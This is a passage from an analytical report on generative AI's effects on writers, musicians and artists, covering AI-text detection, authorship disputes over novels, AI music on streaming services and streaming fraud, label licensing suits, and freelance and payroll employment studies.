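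### Detectors and suspicious readers

Both studies depend on Pangram, which can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). Pangram's developers report a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14% for the version that Chakrabarty and colleagues used. An independent 2025 comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas ranked Pangram best, with almost perfect accuracy on medium and long texts. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, Pangram found almost no AI writing in books from before ChatGPT, which is good evidence against widespread false positives.

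Missed AI text is the bigger worry. An earlier version of Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned models' excerpts, so both studies might classify a novel as human-written if the novelist generated it with a model they had fine-tuned on good books. Reimers and Waldfogel also checked only previews, which an author could write by hand before generating the rest. The true AI share is more likely to be above their estimate than below it.

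False alarms could still matter for the middle row of the table. Chakrabarty and colleagues split each book into short windows and put it in the light band if Pangram flagged even one. If a novel had 200 windows and the 0.04% false alarm rate applied to each independently, about 8% of entirely human novels would be put in that band by mistake. False alarms are much less likely to put a human novel in the band for substantial AI text, which requires flags on more than a quarter of the windows.

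Readers have less information to judge by than the AI detector Pangram and are generally poor at spotting AI prose, though people who use chatbots every day do much better. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Only 38 of them (4.4%) suggested that AI had written the book. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history.

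Some reviewers had good reasons to suspect AI. One complained that a herbal guide had photographs of the wrong plants and an author who didn't exist. Others seem to have meant only that the writing was generic, because two of them accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Complaints about shallow content were more common in reviews that suspected AI than in other critical reviews. "AI-generated" is becoming a way of calling a book bad, which could hurt human authors whose prose is plain or formulaic.

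Suspicion of AI use did not visibly hurt these books. Dibia collected 18 critical reviews of *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, and nine of the reviewers suspected it, yet the book averaged 4.1 stars. Suspected titles also ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the rest. But every book in the study was already a bestseller, so the study could not have found any that suspicion had kept off the lists.

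### Publishers and prize juries

Two cases from 2026 suggest that traditional publishers can be fooled too, although they employ editors to judge prose and should be harder to fool than someone browsing Amazon.

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It collected thousands of ratings on Goodreads, and Hachette, one of the largest American publishers, scheduled its own edition. The Washington Times (2026) reports that early reviews were positive, but many readers later said that AI had written the book. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the American release a day after *The New York Times* showed it evidence of this. In Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages publishing has more questions than answers* (2026), Ballard maintains that the writing was original and mentions that a friend edited the text. The publishing consultant Thad McIlroy objects in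 the same article that Hachette gave her no chance to defend herself.

The other case involved the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") is a first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien about a man who flees gang violence in Haiti and travels through several countries to Canada. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* reports that publishers in more than 20 countries had bought it, including one in Paris that reportedly paid €300,000. On 25 September 2026 the Goncourt academy removed the novel from the longlist, saying that researchers and journalists thought AI had very largely written it.

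Orélien denied this and called the campaign against him racially motivated. Boréal, his Canadian publisher, at first stood by him. According to The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026), it changed its position on 21 October, after outside analysts found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some drafts. It ended its relationship with him, though it still did not know how much AI he had used. In RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026), published the next day, Orélien still insisted that he had written the book. Hürriyet Daily News wrote in September that AI detectors had given different results, but the academy's president told RTL (2026) in October that they had all agreed.

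If Boréal is right, some of the most experienced buyers in publishing paid well for prose that a model had partly written, and didn't notice until other people raised concerns. They cared a great deal who had written the book, and withdrew, but they could not tell by reading it. The story draws on Orélien's lived experience, and that would remain true even if a model had written many of the pages.

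Other prizes allow AI, including Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award for very short science fiction. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, the organisers classed 491 of the 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly AI-made, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another rewrote material that ChatGPT had drafted, changing the ending and fixing its logic. The third said the work felt more like choosing than writing.

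In October, three French technology entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished fiction that people wrote with AI. It launched without a jury or declared prize money, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026).

### Copywriting, news and translation

Most people who write for a living write product descriptions, press releases, manuals and newsletters, usually without a byline, so readers' preference for human authors does little to protect them.

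Companies began using AI for routine writing early. The computer scientist Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated from changes in word use that by late 2024, AI had written or altered up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and the weaker writers gained most. At that speed, six copywriters can do the work of ten, and a company does not need two-thirds more press releases just because they cost less to produce. Advertisements for freelance writing work fell after ChatGPT appeared.

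Newspapers use AI too, often without disclosing it. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran about 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, an AI detector, which flagged around 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. When they checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI. A reporter who attends a council meeting still gathers information a model can't get for itself, but the newspaper may no longer need the reporter to write the article.

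Translators have worked with competent machines for longer than other writers have. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions that adopted Google Translate at different rates and estimated that machine translation prevented about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release, and newer models translate far better, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect since then.

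Book translation long seemed safer from automation than other translation, because style matters more in a novel than in an instruction manual. Some publishers no longer rely on human translators for every novel. TechCentral.ie's *More than half of new US books now contain AI-generated elements* (2026) lists translation among the jobs for which publishers and authors now use AI. In late 2025, French translators' groups protested that Harlequin's French arm, which publishes romances, was dropping its freelance translators. An agency would run the novels through translation software and pay people to correct the result. People would still be involved, but the software would make most of the decisions that a translator used to make.

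Amazon began offering free AI translation to self-published authors in November 2025, at first between English and Spanish and from German into English. An author who sells 300 copies of a novel could not have paid a translator several thousand dollars for a Spanish edition, so no translator loses a commission when Amazon's software produces one. Harlequin, by contrast, had been paying people to translate its books.

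## Music

Streaming services pay musicians much as Kindle Unlimited pays authors, by dividing a shared fund according to use. They have also received a great deal of AI music, but so far people have listened to very little of it.

The most complete figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used software to detect AI music since January 2025. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks were uploaded to the service each day in June 2026, and on the busiest days they made up more than half of all uploads. They account for only 1 to 3% of streams.

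AI-generated tracks made up about 10% of uploads to Deezer when the company began counting them, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By April 2025 the share was 18%, or about 20,000 tracks a day. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports nearly 75,000 a day a year later. These figures imply that other uploads barely changed, from roughly 91,000 a day in April 2025 to 95,000 in April 2026. So musicians don't seem to have cut back as illustrators did on Pixiv, although the 95,000 includes AI-assisted songs and any AI-generated tracks that Deezer's software missed.

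Deezer has a commercial interest in these numbers. It presents itself as the service that protects human artists, and since January 2026 it has sold its detection software to other companies. A high number of uploads makes the software worth buying, and a low share of streams suggests that Deezer's measures work.

Apple's figures are similar, however. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, told Billboard that more than a third of the tracks the service receives are entirely AI-made and that they account for less than 0.5% of usage, according to TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’*. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) reports that Spotify has deleted more than 75 million tracks as spam and kept over 50 million out of its recommendations. Those totals include duplicates and very short tracks, which people can make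 without AI, so they don't show how much AI music Spotify's users hear.

### How fake streams take money from musicians

In 2025, Deezer classified up to 85% of streams of AI tracks on its platform as fraudulent, meaning that somebody used software to play the tracks and collect the royalties.

Fake streams take money from real musicians because a streaming service sets aside a share of its revenue each month and divides it according to each track's share of all streams, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Suppose a small service has €80,000 to pay out and its subscribers play 20 million tracks. Each stream earns 0.4 cents, so a singer with 100,000 streams gets €400. If a fraudster adds 5 million fake streams, the €80,000 has to cover 25 million streams at 0.32 cents each. The singer then gets €320 for the same 100,000 streams, and the fraudster gets €16,000.

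The fraudster's costs are low. Services usually count a stream after about 30 seconds, so one account playing short tracks day and night can produce about 86,000 streams a month. At that rate, 58 subscriptions at €12 each, or about €700 in total, would be enough to produce the 5 million streams. Real fraudsters use many more accounts, because an account that plays nonstop is easy to spot.

People who fake streams to collect royalties need many tracks, since a million plays of one unknown song would attract attention. Song generators can produce thousands of tracks cheaply, and the law firm Venable (2026) argues that this change in incentives is a bigger risk than the quantity of music. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million this way. According to prosecutors, he used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated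 songs and once planned to have 1,040 accounts each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a stream, that would bring in about $3,300 a day.

Fraud doesn't depend on AI, though. Deezer found that 8% of all streams on its service were fraudulent in 2025. Even if AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, they would account for less than a third of the fraud. By the same arithmetic, real people's plays of AI music would make up about 0.15 to 0.45% of Deezer's streams, which is close to Apple's figure.

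Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from the division, which would give the singer her €400 back. It has also begun deleting AI tracks that fraudsters use and those that nobody has played for six months. It says fraud is the main reason people upload AI tracks, but its evidence doesn't establish that, because the 85% is a share of streams, and many of the tracks may belong to hobbyists and have no streams.

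Other services have gone further. According to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, Tidal pays no royalties on AI songs and Bandcamp bans them.

### Why people listen to so little AI music

Deezer attributes the low listening figures to its practice of keeping AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its own playlists, which means subscribers rarely come across them. If that is right, the figures reflect Deezer's rules more than its listeners' taste, which weakens their apparent support for P3, the premise that buyers notice and pay for what people bring.

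Apple's low figure can't be due to listeners avoiding labelled tracks, because its AI share was already low when it announced a public "Made With AI" label in August 2026 (Barmack, 2026, *Apple Music's Big AI Test*). A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone plays a new song by an unknown artist, whether or not a person made it.

AI tracks also compete with the whole history of recorded music. A fairer comparison would use AI's share of streams of songs released since 2025, which must be higher than its share of all streams. In genre fiction, Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at books released since 2023 and found that substantially AI-written books reached about 20% of sales.

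Genuine listening to AI music currently costs human musicians very little. If it took 0.45% of the streams in the example above, the singer would lose less than €2 of her €400. A change in streaming policies is a greater threat to her, since the services could save money by recommending tracks that they own or license cheaply.

### What listeners want and what is in their playlists

In November 2026, the pollster Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. Of these, 80% wanted clear labels on AI music, including songs that people had made with AI's help. Most (69%) thought that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, and 60% wanted it kept out of the main charts (Deezer, 2026).

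Only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out AI-generated music, and 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Respondents were less accepting of some uses of AI than others: 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track using AI with little human involvement, while 45% accepted using AI to produce, mix or master one. A single label for both uses would hide a difference that many respondents care about.

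Most streaming users (74%) thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer compares this with its data on more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October, nearly 57% of whom had at least one such track. These are different groups, so the comparison can't show how many of the 74% were wrong. A figure as high as 57% is possible even if AI-generated tracks are rare. If one saved track in a thousand were AI-generated, someone with 850 saved tracks would have about a 57% chance of having at least one.

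Still, many people clearly have AI music without knowing it, which is unsurprising given how badly listeners did in Deezer's 2025 blind test.

Americans have become less positive about AI in music. In the United States, 37% of respondents called AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points in a year. In Brazil, 61% did. The research company Luminate also found that Americans' interest in AI music fell during 2025, though about a third of those surveyed were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

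### AI acts that found an audience

The Velvet Sundown, the AI band that reached about a million monthly listeners in 2025, benefited from the kind of recommendations that Deezer now withholds. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that the band's songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. The band's creators also circulated AI-generated photographs of the imaginary musicians.

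Spotify responded a year later. Since September 2026 it has put an "AI Persona" badge on artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated, and by default it leaves their music out of recommendations. Spotify said listeners had complained about profiles that seemed human but were not. Dutton's account of art as performance would predict that complaint.

An AI act can keep its audience when its maker is open about using AI. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes lyrics from her own life and uses the song generator Suno to produce the music and the voice of a singer called Xania Monet. The press had already explained how she worked when one of the songs entered a Billboard radio chart in November 2025. Jones contributed the lived experience that people are said to bring to creative work, but she didn't need a singer, a band or a producer.

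Chart compilers differ on whether to include songs made with AI. In January 2026 a song by Jacub, a partly AI-made act, topped Spotify's Swedish chart, but the Swedish record industry kept it off the official national chart. Billboard allows AI songs on its charts and uses Deezer's software to identify them.

### Background music, production libraries and session work

Listeners are least likely to care who made a piece of music when they are barely paying attention to it. In late 2024 the journalist Liz Pelly reported that Spotify had been filling playlists for studying, sleeping and relaxing with cheap tracks from production companies, many of them under invented artist names. The musicians typically received a flat fee. People who played these playlists were often already hearing unknown musicians under false names, so replacing those musicians with a model would change little for the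 listener.

Spotify's badge would often miss this kind of substitution. It covers artists who present a realistic but AI-generated identity, and Spotify says it isn't about how the music was made. An account called "Rainy Piano", with a photograph of a window, has no invented person to label. Spotify says it tries to keep low-effort content out of its recommendations, but its software may not classify a pleasant generated piano piece as low-effort.

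Production libraries are the musical equivalent of stock-image sites. They license ready-made tracks for corporate videos, podcasts and television, usually to clients who want short, cheerful music that won't cause copyright problems. If these clients behave like the stock-image buyers Goldberg and Lam studied, many will choose AI tracks when those suit their needs. They could also generate the music themselves, though some may hesitate while courts decide whether the generators were trained legally.

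In advertising, famous songs are probably the hardest music for AI to replace, because they give a campaign associations that no generated tune has. Music that viewers wouldn't recognise anyway is easier to replace.

Session musicians are paid to play on other people's recordings. Songwriters have also hired them for demos, rough recordings that show a publisher or a star how a song might sound. An AI music generator can now turn a lyric and a hummed melody into a passable demo within minutes. A producer making a final recording has more reason to hire a particular drummer, whose playing he knows and who can respond to the singer in the room.

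Deezer's figures would not capture any of this, because an advertiser's generated jingle may never reach a streaming service. The musician who would have played on it loses a fee but no streams. Streaming contributed very little to the incomes of the musicians Prey and de Rijk surveyed, so for many of them the fees matter more. Many also play live, where AI competes with them much less.

### The CISAC forecast

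In 2024 the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that by 2028 AI would put nearly 25% of music creators' revenue at risk, or as much as €4 billion. It produced the forecast for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. Deezer took part in the study and still cites it, most recently in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

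The forecast assumed that by 2028 generated music would account for about 20% of streaming services' revenue and about 60% of production libraries' revenue. The streaming figure now looks much too high. Genuine listening to fully AI-generated music on Deezer and Apple Music is below 0.5%, so it would have to grow about fortyfold in two years. That could happen only if the services began promoting AI music or listeners started seeking it out. The figure for production libraries is more plausible, for the same reasons that stock images are vulnerable, but the libraries are private businesses whose revenue is harder to check.

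Payments to musicians have kept growing. Spotify's total payouts rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, according to a company statement that MyJoyOnline republished. Wieduwilt, who writes about AI for musicians, says they have since grown by another 10%, while the industry's income from other sources grew by 4%.

That doesn't refute the forecast, which compares creators' income with what they would have earned without AI. If €4 billion is nearly a quarter of the total, PMP expected creators to earn more than €16 billion in 2028 without AI, so they could lose €4 billion and still earn roughly what they do now. Spotify's payouts go to record companies as well as songwriters, and they rise when Spotify raises its prices. But CISAC's members want AI companies to pay for licences, and a large forecast loss helps their case.

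### Who gets paid under the record labels' AI licences

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and its rival Udio for training on their recordings without permission. Universal and Warner settled with Udio in 2025, and Warner settled with Suno that November. Sony had settled with neither by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). In *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, Angelo (2026) describes the licences that came with the settlements as a way to turn AI companies from lawsuit targets into paying customers.

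Suno then signed deals with the music companies BMG and Believe, and in September 2026 it replaced all its models with a new family called v6. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, said v6 was trained on licensed music and records of which songs users preferred, and on nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Within ten days Universal and Sony sued again, alleging that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

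Suno also faces legal trouble over its older models. The company has admitted in court that it took audio from YouTube for training, and in July a Munich court ruled against it in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society. Investors had valued Suno at $5.4 billion before both of these setbacks, but after the record companies had sued it.

Universal has licensed its music to ElevenLabs, a company best known for AI voices. Universal Music Group (2026) says that fans will be able to remix and mash up songs by participating artists. These remixes could complement the original recordings if they send people back to them, whereas a generator that writes new songs from a prompt competes with them.

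Under the v6 deals, Suno pays part of its revenue to the labels, which decide how to divide it among artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). The companies have not published the terms or named the artists who agreed. When the labels announced their 2025 deals, they said that artists could choose whether to take part and would be paid, according to mxdwn.

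That promise may not reach everyone on a recording. The American Federation of Musicians, a union with 70,000 members, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings to AI companies "without compensation or credit". Its agreement with the labels has a "new use" clause, under which the players on a recording earn more when the label uses it for a new purpose. Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) reports that the union accuses the labels of breaching the agreement by not declaring which recordings the licences covered and not making sure that the players on them got paid.

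Even if the money were divided fairly, each share might be small. Suppose a label received $10 million a year for a catalogue of two million recordings and split it evenly. Each recording would earn $5 a year, which the singer, the players and the label would have to share. A label could instead pay by popularity, but then most of the money would go to stars.

The licences also pay for recordings that already exist. A violinist who played on a hit in 1998 might get a small payment under the union's reading of its contract, but one who left music college this year isn't on any of the licensed recordings and would get nothing for the sessions that producers no longer book.

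## Jobs and earnings in payroll, census and freelance data

Records of jobs and pay might show lost work that streaming figures can't, such as the sessions producers no longer book or the posters café owners no longer commission. Freelance marketplaces log the jobs clients post, employers report their payrolls to the government, and the Census Bureau asks a sample of households what they earn.

Writers on freelance sites have clearly lost work since late 2022, but American artists' average earnings had not fallen by 2024. Film studios and publishers have cut many jobs, though AI is only one possible reason.

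### Freelance work in the first year after ChatGPT

According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, generative AI's early effects may not appear in ordinary employment statistics, partly because staff jobs combine many tasks under rigid contracts. Economists looked first at freelance sites, where clients buy one job at a time.

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) covers about 1.4 million job posts on a large global freelance marketplace from July 2021 to July 2023. It compares writing, software and engineering jobs, which ChatGPT might do, with data entry, audio and video jobs, which it classes as manual. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the first group had fallen 21% relative to the second. In the 2024 working paper, the fall for writing alone was 30%. Posts for image work fell 17% relative to manual jobs after DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable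 Diffusion came out. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and better paid, but more freelancers competed for each one.

The result for images is less certain than the one for writing. In the working paper's descriptive statistics, writing fell from 10.0% of all posts to 7.9% after ChatGPT, while the manual jobs' share grew by about a tenth. But graphic design's share also grew by about a tenth after the image generators arrived, from 22.2% to 24.3%, so total design posts roughly kept pace with the manual jobs. The 17% estimate is based on changes in the logarithm of posts in each country and week, so many small markets can outweigh a few large ones.

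*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than three million freelance job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 skills. GPT-4o, with people checking its answers, labelled each skill as one that a language model could replace, could help with or would not affect. Posts for the replaceable skills fell 25% relative to the unaffected ones, but only 7% in absolute terms. By rough arithmetic, this implies that demand for the unaffected skills grew by about a quarter (0.93 ÷ 0.75 = 1.24). Freelance writers and translators therefore had slightly fewer jobs to bid for than before, and missed the growth in demand for unaffected skills.

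The losses were concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Posts fell 59% for writing "About Us" pages, 52% for property descriptions, and 23% for translation in western European languages. Posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled and machine learning posts rose 24%, but few copywriters could switch to either kind of work.

### Earnings and the best freelancers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest marketplaces, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected fields, and earned 5.2% less. The figures were almost identical for designers, image editors and artists after image generators were released.

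Differences in measurement explain part of the gap between 2% and 30%. The average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' sample started one job every two to three months, and the scale they used to handle the many months with no new jobs makes percentage changes look smaller. They estimate that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth. They also couldn't see freelancers who had closed their accounts. On the site Demirci and colleagues studied, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire, so some clients may have stopped posting jobs they would never have filled.

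Hui and colleagues found no sign that the best freelancers were safest, as they should have been if clients notice and pay for what people bring to their work (P3). On six measures of quality, including past earnings, success rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, strong freelancers were no better protected than weak ones and may have lost more, although many of the estimates are imprecise. Weaker freelancers may have gained more from using AI themselves. Stronger ones charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute arrived.

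Freelancers also faced more competition from one another for each job. Knowledge at Wharton reports on a study by Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans of how 312,143 freelancers applied for jobs before and after ChatGPT. Many newcomers entered the market after its release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another study in which the number of active freelancers in writing and translation fell, but more slowly than the number of jobs.

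### Platform data up to 2026

These results date from when clients were using GPT-3.5, early GPT-4 and the first popular image generators. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) extends the evidence to March 2026, using 2.26 million Upwork contracts won by 49,610 freelancers. Since ChatGPT's release, translators, the most exposed group, have won about 7% fewer contracts relative to freelancers with no exposure. The gap was 9.6% over the last four quarters. Writers' exposure scores are about four-fifths of translators', which implies a recent gap of roughly 8% for writers.

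Siddiq and Zhang also measured what clients base their hiring on. They used a statistical model to predict each freelancer's number of contracts from the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate, then used Shapley values to calculate how much each contributes. For example, if reputation alone raises a prediction by 4 contracts, price alone by 2, and both together by 5, then reputation contributes 4 if added first and 3 if added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. Price contributes 2 or 1, so its value is 1.5.

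In the most exposed categories, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% after ChatGPT, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Part of the fall is automatic, because the four contributions must add up to a total that was also falling, but the rise in price's contribution is not. Clients buying text seem to care less about who the writer is and more about price, the opposite of what P3 predicts.

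Siddiq and Zhang explain this as commoditisation, meaning that clients treat freelancers as interchangeable because they expect AI to even out the quality of the work. Their more direct tests of this explanation give weaker evidence. For example, demand for highly qualified freelancers in exposed categories fell towards demand for other freelancers. But when they randomly shuffled the exposure scores among job categories, about a third of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large.

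Demand for freelance content writing has kept falling. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (November 2026) reports that Upwork posts for it fell more than twice as fast as posts overall over two years. People also used ChatGPT heavily for this kind of writing. Among AI-related posts, demand was shifting towards creative production, such as larger projects where clients want a freelancer who can use AI for part of the work.

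The evidence on images is mixed. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* claims that AI has not reduced demand for illustration, image editing or video editing, but Upwork makes money from these jobs. It also notes that most of the ten most-wanted skills in each category have stayed the same, which could be true even if demand for all of them were falling. The claim fits the steady share of design posts in Demirci and colleagues' data, but it fits less well with the lower earnings Hui and colleagues found, or with the Bangladeshi interviews in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, where seven of the 11 people in design and media said AI was replacing work.

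Companies' accounts show a much steeper drop in freelance spending. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, which handles other firms' payments. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. Stevens estimates that the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending.

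But Stevens included only firms that had used marketplaces in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Some of these firms would have stopped using them by 2025 even without AI, and the sample has no newer customers to offset them. The records also don't separate creative work, such as logo design, from other work, such as building a database.

In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026), the Oxford researcher Fabian Stephany argues that freelancers who sell one narrow, easily described task are losing out, while those who sell a bundle of skills can do well. A branding consultant who combines design with market research can leave routine design to AI and charge for the rest. This is the focus mechanism Gans and Goldfarb described, but it helps only people who already have the other skills.

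### Artists' earnings in national data

Freelance sites cover only part of the market. Makridis looked at American artists as a whole in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, comparing artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models between 2017 and 2024. He used employers' reports of jobs and wages, which leave out the self-employed, and the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau household survey that includes them.

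His result depends on exposure scores from research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Siddiq and Zhang also used that research, but their scores for some occupations are very different from his.

| Occupation | Makridis | Siddiq and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 | – |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Producers and directors | about 0.50 | 0.26 |
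| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27–0.28 | – |
| Actors | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Dancers | 0.04 | – |

Siddiq and Zhang count only tasks that a language model alone could cut the time for by at least half. Makridis's scores are higher, apparently because they also include tasks for which the model would need other software. Both sets of scores cover language models, not image generators. Siddiq and Zhang give illustrators a score of 0.05 and graphic designers zero, which puts designers in the comparison group. If image generators have reduced designers' work, the study understates writers' losses.

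Makridis found no general fall in earnings. In the employers' data, pay was slightly higher in the more exposed occupations, but the difference could easily be chance. In the household data, more exposed artists earned modestly more in 2023, but the gain faded in 2024. Employment results were mixed, and some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023.

The rise in hours from 2022 to 2024 was clearer. An artist who earns $40,000 makes $25 an hour if she works 1,600 hours, but about $22.70 if she works 1,760. Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, suggests that artists may be producing more versions and experimenting more without being paid more for it. He warns that artists may still be at risk of displacement even though their earnings have not collapsed.

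Average earnings should also be interpreted with caution, because a person who gives up illustration to teach no longer counts as an illustrator, and the average rises if low earners leave first. If three illustrators earn $8,000 and seven earn $30,000, the average is $23,400. If the three leave, the average rises to $30,000, even though the other seven earn the same as before.

Actors and dancers in the comparison group were also recovering from the pandemic, and American screen actors were on strike for nearly four months in 2023. The recovery would make AI look more harmful to the other artists than it was, and the strike would make it look less harmful. The data end in 2024, before many of the models that now compete with artists came out.

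### Why creative industries are losing jobs

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) finds that American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. Previous losses on this scale came only with the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Film, television and sound recording account for nearly half of the losses, and film and television have lost almost a third of their jobs. Publishing has lost more than 70,000. Jobs in live entertainment are still growing.

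These figures count everyone who works in an industry, including a studio's accountants, and miss an illustrator on staff at a toy company. They also leave out most freelancers. So they can fall sharply while artists' overall earnings hold steady.

Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is shrinking while in-person entertainment grows. That is what AI would be expected to do, but other changes would produce the same pattern:

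- **The end of the streaming boom.** Streaming services spent heavily on new shows to attract subscribers, lost money, and cut production.
- **Offshoring.** Studios have moved production to cheaper countries. They can't do the same with a concert in Chicago.
- **Consolidation.** Companies that merge need fewer people.
- **Social media.** Viewers spend more time on videos by independent creators, who are rarely on a studio's payroll, and advertisers have followed them.

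Publishing had been losing newspaper and magazine jobs for decades before ChatGPT. Live entertainment had lost a huge number of jobs in the pandemic and had more room to grow.

California's creative industries lost about 114,000 jobs, or 14%, between late 2022 and 2025. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) argues that AI is not to blame, because employment grew in the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to it. Writers and artists gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them. If AI were the main cause, the most exposed occupations should have lost jobs.

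The report also divides the losses into a national, an industry and a regional part. Suppose a state has 1,000 film jobs and loses 180. If total national employment grew by 2%, the state would be expected to gain 20 film jobs, which is the national part. If film jobs fell by 10% nationally, the state would be expected to lose 100 instead, so the industry part is a loss of 120. The state lost 80 more jobs than that, and these are the regional part. By this method, about half of California's losses came from conditions in California, such as high housing costs.

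That calculation can't rule out AI as a cause, though, because any job losses AI caused nationwide would be part of the industry's troubles. The growth of exposed occupations is better evidence, but the exposed group includes software developers, whose numbers could hide losses among artists.

Otis College's researchers also interviewed more than 20 creative professionals, none of whom described AI as having replaced a whole role. People who had already lost their jobs were probably less likely to be interviewed. In post-production, AI reliably did tasks with a clear right answer, such as removing a wire from a shot or logging footage, but someone then had to check the result. A national survey found that 43% of film and sound-recording businesses used AI in late 2025, about twice the average for all businesses, but several studios said they used it mainly for tasks like billing and email.

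On this evidence, AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses up to 2025. It could have contributed, particularly in the last year, when losses picked up again. Politano notes that media companies have reasons to keep quiet about using AI, because it could anger the public and weaken their copyrights.

### People starting out

Payroll totals can also hold steady while it becomes harder to get a first job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines this with the US government's monthly household survey up to September 2026. It covers all kinds of work, not just creative jobs. In one set of estimates, employment changed as follows:

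| Age group | Most exposed occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | +0.2% | +7.9% |
| 30 to 49 | +8.6% | +3.6% |

Young workers fell 8.4 points behind older ones in exposed occupations but gained 4.3 points on them elsewhere, a difference of 12.7 points. The number of young people in exposed jobs did not fall, but they missed out on growth, much as freelance writers did in Teutloff and colleagues' data. The margins of error are wide, and in several variants of the analysis the gap could be zero.

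The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment, and a British study that found the firms most exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. Teutloff and colleagues found that clients posted fewer jobs for novices even in skills that AI complements.

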